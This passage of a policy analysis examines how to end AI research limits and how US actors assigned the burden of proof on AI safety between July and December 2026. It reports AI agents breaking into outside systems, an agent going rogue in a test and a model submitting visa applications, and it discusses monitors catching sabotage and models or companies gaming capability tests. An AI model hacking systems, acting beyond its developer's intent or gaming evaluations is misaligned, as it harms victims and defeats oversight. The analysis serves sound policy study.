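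The payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding that chance to 10% would require each country to give up about 5.2 units from the first day, far more than either would accept. The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more reliable, because it follows from chips accumulating while capabilities stand still. Negotiators could slow that shrinkage by limiting new chips as well as training.

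Finke's four-month notice period can also become too long in the model. The catch-up time falls to about four months by month 32. Soon afterwards, a country that gave notice after discovering cheating could fall behind before it was free to restart. A long agreement should therefore let a country respond to proven cheating at once, and keep the notice period for other reasons to leave.

### Expiry dates and open-ended limits

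Suppose a limit on research comes up for review, with a 25% chance that the evidence clearly shows it is safe to resume, a 15% chance that it clearly shows danger, and a 60% chance that it is inconclusive. Research would resume in 85% of cases if the limit expires unless its supporters prove danger, but in only 25% if the limit continues until developers prove safety. The choice between an expiry date and an open-ended limit affects the outcome more than any likely improvement in the evidence.

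Expiry dates make a permanent ban less likely and force a government to justify its restrictions again. But a developer that expects the limit to lapse has little reason to produce evidence of safety and, as Finke notes, can use the time to prepare for a rush afterwards. Open-ended limits give developers a strong reason to do the safety work, but a cautious regulator has little reason ever to accept it. Regulators are blamed for disasters but rarely for delays, because few people will ever know that a delayed medicine would have saved them.

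The measures differ in how much harm they do, which suggests they should end in different ways. Reporting can continue indefinitely because it does little harm. A rule against running the research loop without people can stay in force until a company shows that it can keep control, since people can do useful research in the meantime. A halt should expire unless its supporters renew it. A country acting alone could reasonably halt for about a year at most, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would catch up in that time.

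A halt should end in stages. In Gan's plan for a 12-month pause, a laboratory whose computing power has quadrupled needs to devote only an eighth of it to capabilities to restore the old pace. If the laboratory went back to using half, that pace would double at once. The regulator could start the laboratory at an eighth and raise the share in steps as safety test results came in.

The government could also stop companies from simply waiting for the expiry date by counting only the days on which they supplied the measurements the law required. A laboratory that withheld its data for three months would then wait three months longer than its competitors.

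## A worked case: who was asked to prove what in the United States, July to December 2026

Between July and December 2026, the United States government heard the warning about AI research automation, rejected mandatory limits and obtained voluntary promises from six companies. The promises should help outsiders see more of what the laboratories are doing, but no company has to show that automated research is safe before continuing it.

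### From the July statement to the December deadlines

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

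On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had gone rogue in a security test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. The bill applies to a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend.

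In his essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations such as METR, the same continuing access as employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models.
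2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, without assuming that anyone can easily verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require other companies to match it. He wrote that under pacing, companies would continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

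Leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also publicly supported slowing down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, denied that safety and speed conflict. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes him as telling reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Huang had a financial stake in the issue because Nvidia profits when laboratories buy more chips.

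President Trump sided with Huang on speed. On 29 September he promised not to "stifle" AI and hosted AI company leaders at the White House. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The one-page Accord calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

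A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies set the first dates for keeping the Accord's promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

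| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

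On 30 November, three days before the task force set these dates, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more demanding proposal. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

### The claim that decided the response

The July statement was about acceleration, and Amodei listed acceleration as his first concern, but the government responded mainly to the break-ins. The Accord's controls are meant to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Kill Switch Act also depends on an AI system doing something its developer did not intend.

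The break-ins understandably got more attention, because they had identifiable victims and people could see that something had gone wrong without accepting a forecast. But controls designed to prevent break-ins would not detect a tenfold speedup in research at a laboratory whose agents broke no rules. Such a speedup could leave people unable to check the work.

The Accord does call for companies to monitor their models' capabilities, and a company could use that monitoring to track how much AI is accelerating research, but none of the December deadlines requires this. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Research automation could fit under the last heading. The advisers should state how fast AI is speeding up research and how they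 know, because the government's other measures could work as intended and still leave this unknown.

### Whose expertise counted

The government negotiated the Accord with chief executives, who know their companies well but have a lot of money at stake. When a chief executive says that companies can police themselves, the claim serves the company's interest. The employees' request for tools that could slow their own employers deserved more weight, and the Accord did not address it.

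The task force commissioned a report from scientific advisers 16 days after the companies signed the Accord, so the government chose its first measures before asking for a broad assessment of the risks. That order is defensible for measures that impose little burden, because they don't need much evidence, but it makes the Accord a poor indication of how large the government thinks the danger is.

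Outside experts had even less influence over how the government tests frontier models. Officials reviewed a voluntary testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

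The government may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. Companies could train models to pass tests they had seen, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Those are reasons to withhold the test questions, but the government could still publish which dangers it tests for, what result counts as a failure and what happens next. Without that information, outside experts can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

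### Where the burden of proof moved

The Accord moved part of the burden of production, the duty to bring evidence. The companies have promised to let auditors in, whereas previously an outsider who suspected a problem often had to find the evidence without their help. The burden of persuasion did not move, so research continues if an audit is inconclusive.

The main proposals of these months would divide the burden in very different ways.

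| Proposal or agreement | Who has to show what | Result if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The government shows that a system can cause catastrophic harm | The system keeps running |
| Amodei's first step | The company shows evaluators that it keeps its safety commitments | Evaluators report the failure |
| White House Accord | The company shows an auditor and its board that it has the promised controls | Research continues |
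| Altman and Brockman's limits | The company shows that its safeguards are adequate | AI stays below the next limit |

Only the limits proposed by Altman and Brockman would make a developer prove safety before going further. Amodei's definition of pacing is similar, since evaluators have to confirm that a company has taken enough time, but his first step alone would let a company continue after a bad report.

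The government had already put the full burden of proof on a developer once, when the June export controls required Anthropic to strengthen the security of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models before customers could use them again. Anthropic's researchers face no such test before using a new model to build the next one, although that may be the more dangerous use. The controls were aimed at misuse by outsiders, while the case for slowing AI research automation is mostly about what a model might do inside the laboratory.

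### An auditor without a standard

The companies have to adopt "minimum internal standards", but there is no common standard of proof for the December dates. Suppose one company requires its monitors to catch 99% of attempted sabotage in tests, and another requires only 80%. Both could pass an audit that checks only whether they follow their own rules. The auditors' reports would be hard to compare, and the company with the lower standard would have little reason to raise it.

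The companies also promised only to hire auditors, and as Stan points out, nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline on the list before an outsider had examined a single model. If the first audits took three months, they would end about six months after the Accord. At the doubling time METR measured in November, AI time horizons would by then be about three times as long as when the companies signed, so the auditors might be reporting on models that the companies had already replaced.

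Some companies have gone further than the Accord requires. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

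An embedded evaluator can see from the first day how a company uses a model in its own research, while an auditor who arrives before a release may see only the finished product. The government could therefore improve the Accord considerably by specifying that auditors examine internal research systems. The other signatories might reasonably want to know first how Anthropic and OpenAI protect their secrets, but both companies now have working arrangements that others could copy.

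### Which costs the government counted

The administration gave most weight to the downsides of slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and expects AI to have a bigger effect than the Industrial Revolution. Among the risks of not slowing down, officials took clearer account of hacking and biological misuse than of the possibility that AI research itself would run out of control.

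On the invented figures used earlier to rank measures, outside monitoring was worth having if the risk of catastrophe was above 0.5%, and limits on research were worth having if it was above 4%. An official who accepted these figures and thought the risk was 2% would choose monitoring without limits, which is roughly what the government did. But the same official should also have wanted compulsory reports on automated research, which were worth having above 0.2%. The administration could reply that compulsory reports need a statute and the Accord did not, but that is a reason to start with promises, not to oppose the statute.

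It is hard to tell from a company's disclosures how dangerous it thinks its technology is. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Disclosing a risk gives a company more protection if investors later sue, so Anthropic had a reason to include even unlikely disasters, although the warning seems to go against its interest.

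### Dates instead of triggers

The Accord sets deadlines but no conditions that would trigger a slowdown. Each company must hire an auditor by 31 December regardless of how fast AI progresses, and nothing the auditor finds would oblige anyone to slow down. The Accord leaves room for a tougher response by mentioning future "laws or regulations", but it doesn't say what would prompt one. Since the government has imposed no slowdown, it has set no conditions for ending one either.

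The Kill Switch Act comes closer to having a trigger. Its definition of losing control is broad enough that a coding agent that deleted the wrong files might meet it, but the power covers only systems capable of catastrophic harm. Even then, the bill would allow the Secretary to act but not require him to. The duty to build the switch in advance may be more useful than this power, because a company that has never tested whether it can stop thousands of agents could take days to obey an order that needs to take effect within minutes.

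This bill would also do little about acceleration, which can happen without a model doing anything unintended. Congress could add a second trigger based on the speed of research, with a milder response, such as more frequent reports.

#### Limits based on perplexity

Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a company that reaches a limit must stop until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

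Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using it. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score means better predictions. Each limit would be a score that no company could go below without proof.

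Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate on the same text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

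Kaplan's objections are strong. A company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Such a model could automate research while staying within the limit. A company could also stay within the limit by deliberately making a model's predictions slightly worse. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore slow the most visible progress while encouraging reinforcement learning, which can reward models for gaming their tests.

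A limit that a company may pass only with proof is still defensible. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July statement, and they now disagree about how to measure AI, a much narrower dispute than whether to pace it. Laboratories could use several measures, including performance on long research tasks, and stop at whichever limit they reach first. Someone outside the companies would have to run the tests and judge the safeguards, because otherwise each laboratory would decide whether it had met its own burden of proof.

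### The case for the Accord

The administration can argue that it chose the only measures available in time. The companies accepted dates about nine weeks after signing the Accord, while Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. If Congress had fixed technical requirements in law when that report came out, companies might now be running the wrong tests.

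Trump also argued that frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. On this view, a regulator that knows less than the companies could easily impose controls that look reassuring and achieve nothing. It is better to have engineers design the controls, learn from the first audits and write any law afterwards. The Accord is also easy to reverse. The country has lost very little if the warning is false, and the government can still do more if it is true.

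The companies have reasons to keep promises that no court can enforce. The June export controls showed that the government can take a model off the market, and the task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and breaking a public safety promise would make any company look worse to a jury. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", so investors may care about the promises too.

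This argument is most convincing as a case for governments to start with measures that impose little burden while the evidence is unsettled, and much less convincing as a case for keeping those measures voluntary.

### The case against it

Critics can object that the government has responded to a failure of self-policing by relying on more self-policing. On the day the companies signed the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety-monitoring team, the first item due in December, would not have helped if executives had ignored it too. A board committee or an auditor might have helped, but only if it had learned of the warnings in time and had the power to make the company respond.

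Trump's point about complexity also supports the opposite conclusion. If outsiders can hardly understand the models, they can't prove that a model is dangerous, and a rule that requires that proof will never apply. Its developers are better placed to show that it is safe. If even they can't, its complexity is a reason for caution.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. Liability would help with ordinary hacking, because victims could sue, so companies would spend more on prevention. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns and has no reason to fear a lawsuit if nobody survives to sue. For such harm, somebody has to check the company's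 safeguards beforehand.

The Accord also covers only its six signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer, so it makes no progress on Amodei's third step. The administration could fairly say that promises from the leading American companies are a good start, and Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sounded more satisfied when he announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If the government stops here, it will have improved the evidence about AI without deciding what evidence would make it act.

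The critics are right on that point. The administration could have kept its light-touch approach and still specified, for example, that any company that shut out its auditor would face compulsory inspection. Such a rule would not hurt a company that intends to keep its promises.

### The antitrust suit

Amodei's second step ran into legal trouble within a week. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

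The subscribers must prove that an agreement existed. Statements by several chief executives that the industry should slow down are weak evidence of one, since each executive could have reached that view alone. But an actual agreement to limit progress, such as the one Altman and Brockman propose, would be much easier to challenge. Customers would get worse products than competition would have given them, at least in the short run, and the companies would save money on development.

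Antitrust law adds to the burden on companies that want to slow down together for safety, because they may have to defend their agreement in court. A company that races ahead doesn't have to justify that decision to anyone. Suspicion of safety agreements is reasonable, since they could be a cover for keeping out smaller rivals or saving on research. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

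Guidance might be enough to let companies share test methods and incident reports. A shared limit on progress is riskier, and would be safest if Congress required it. The companies would then be obeying a law, and courts could see its purpose. The law could also let new competitors grow freely until their models reached the same capabilities.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A subpoena doesn't need the President's signature, so a committee could request the unpublished testing framework and demand measurements of research automation that the companies now disclose voluntarily. That would shift more of the burden of production without a new law, though the committee would need to protect details that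 could help other developers speed up.

Changing the burden of persuasion is harder. The Kill Switch Act lapses when the old Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A bill that required only reports and access for evaluators would be more likely to get that many votes than one that limited research, because members who disagree about the danger could still support it.

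Congress could also learn from California, where SB 53 already legally requires some of this disclosure. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries out that law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One test of the state's approach will be whether officials can check companies' summaries of the risks from their internal models against the underlying evidence.

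The most useful federal law would make the Accord's access compulsory, include internal research systems in the audits and specify what triggers each company's duty to prove more. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February. If its conclusions specify the measurement that would justify limiting research, Congress could write it into the law. If they don't, the next company to find that its research has sped up sharply will again decide for itself whether to continue.
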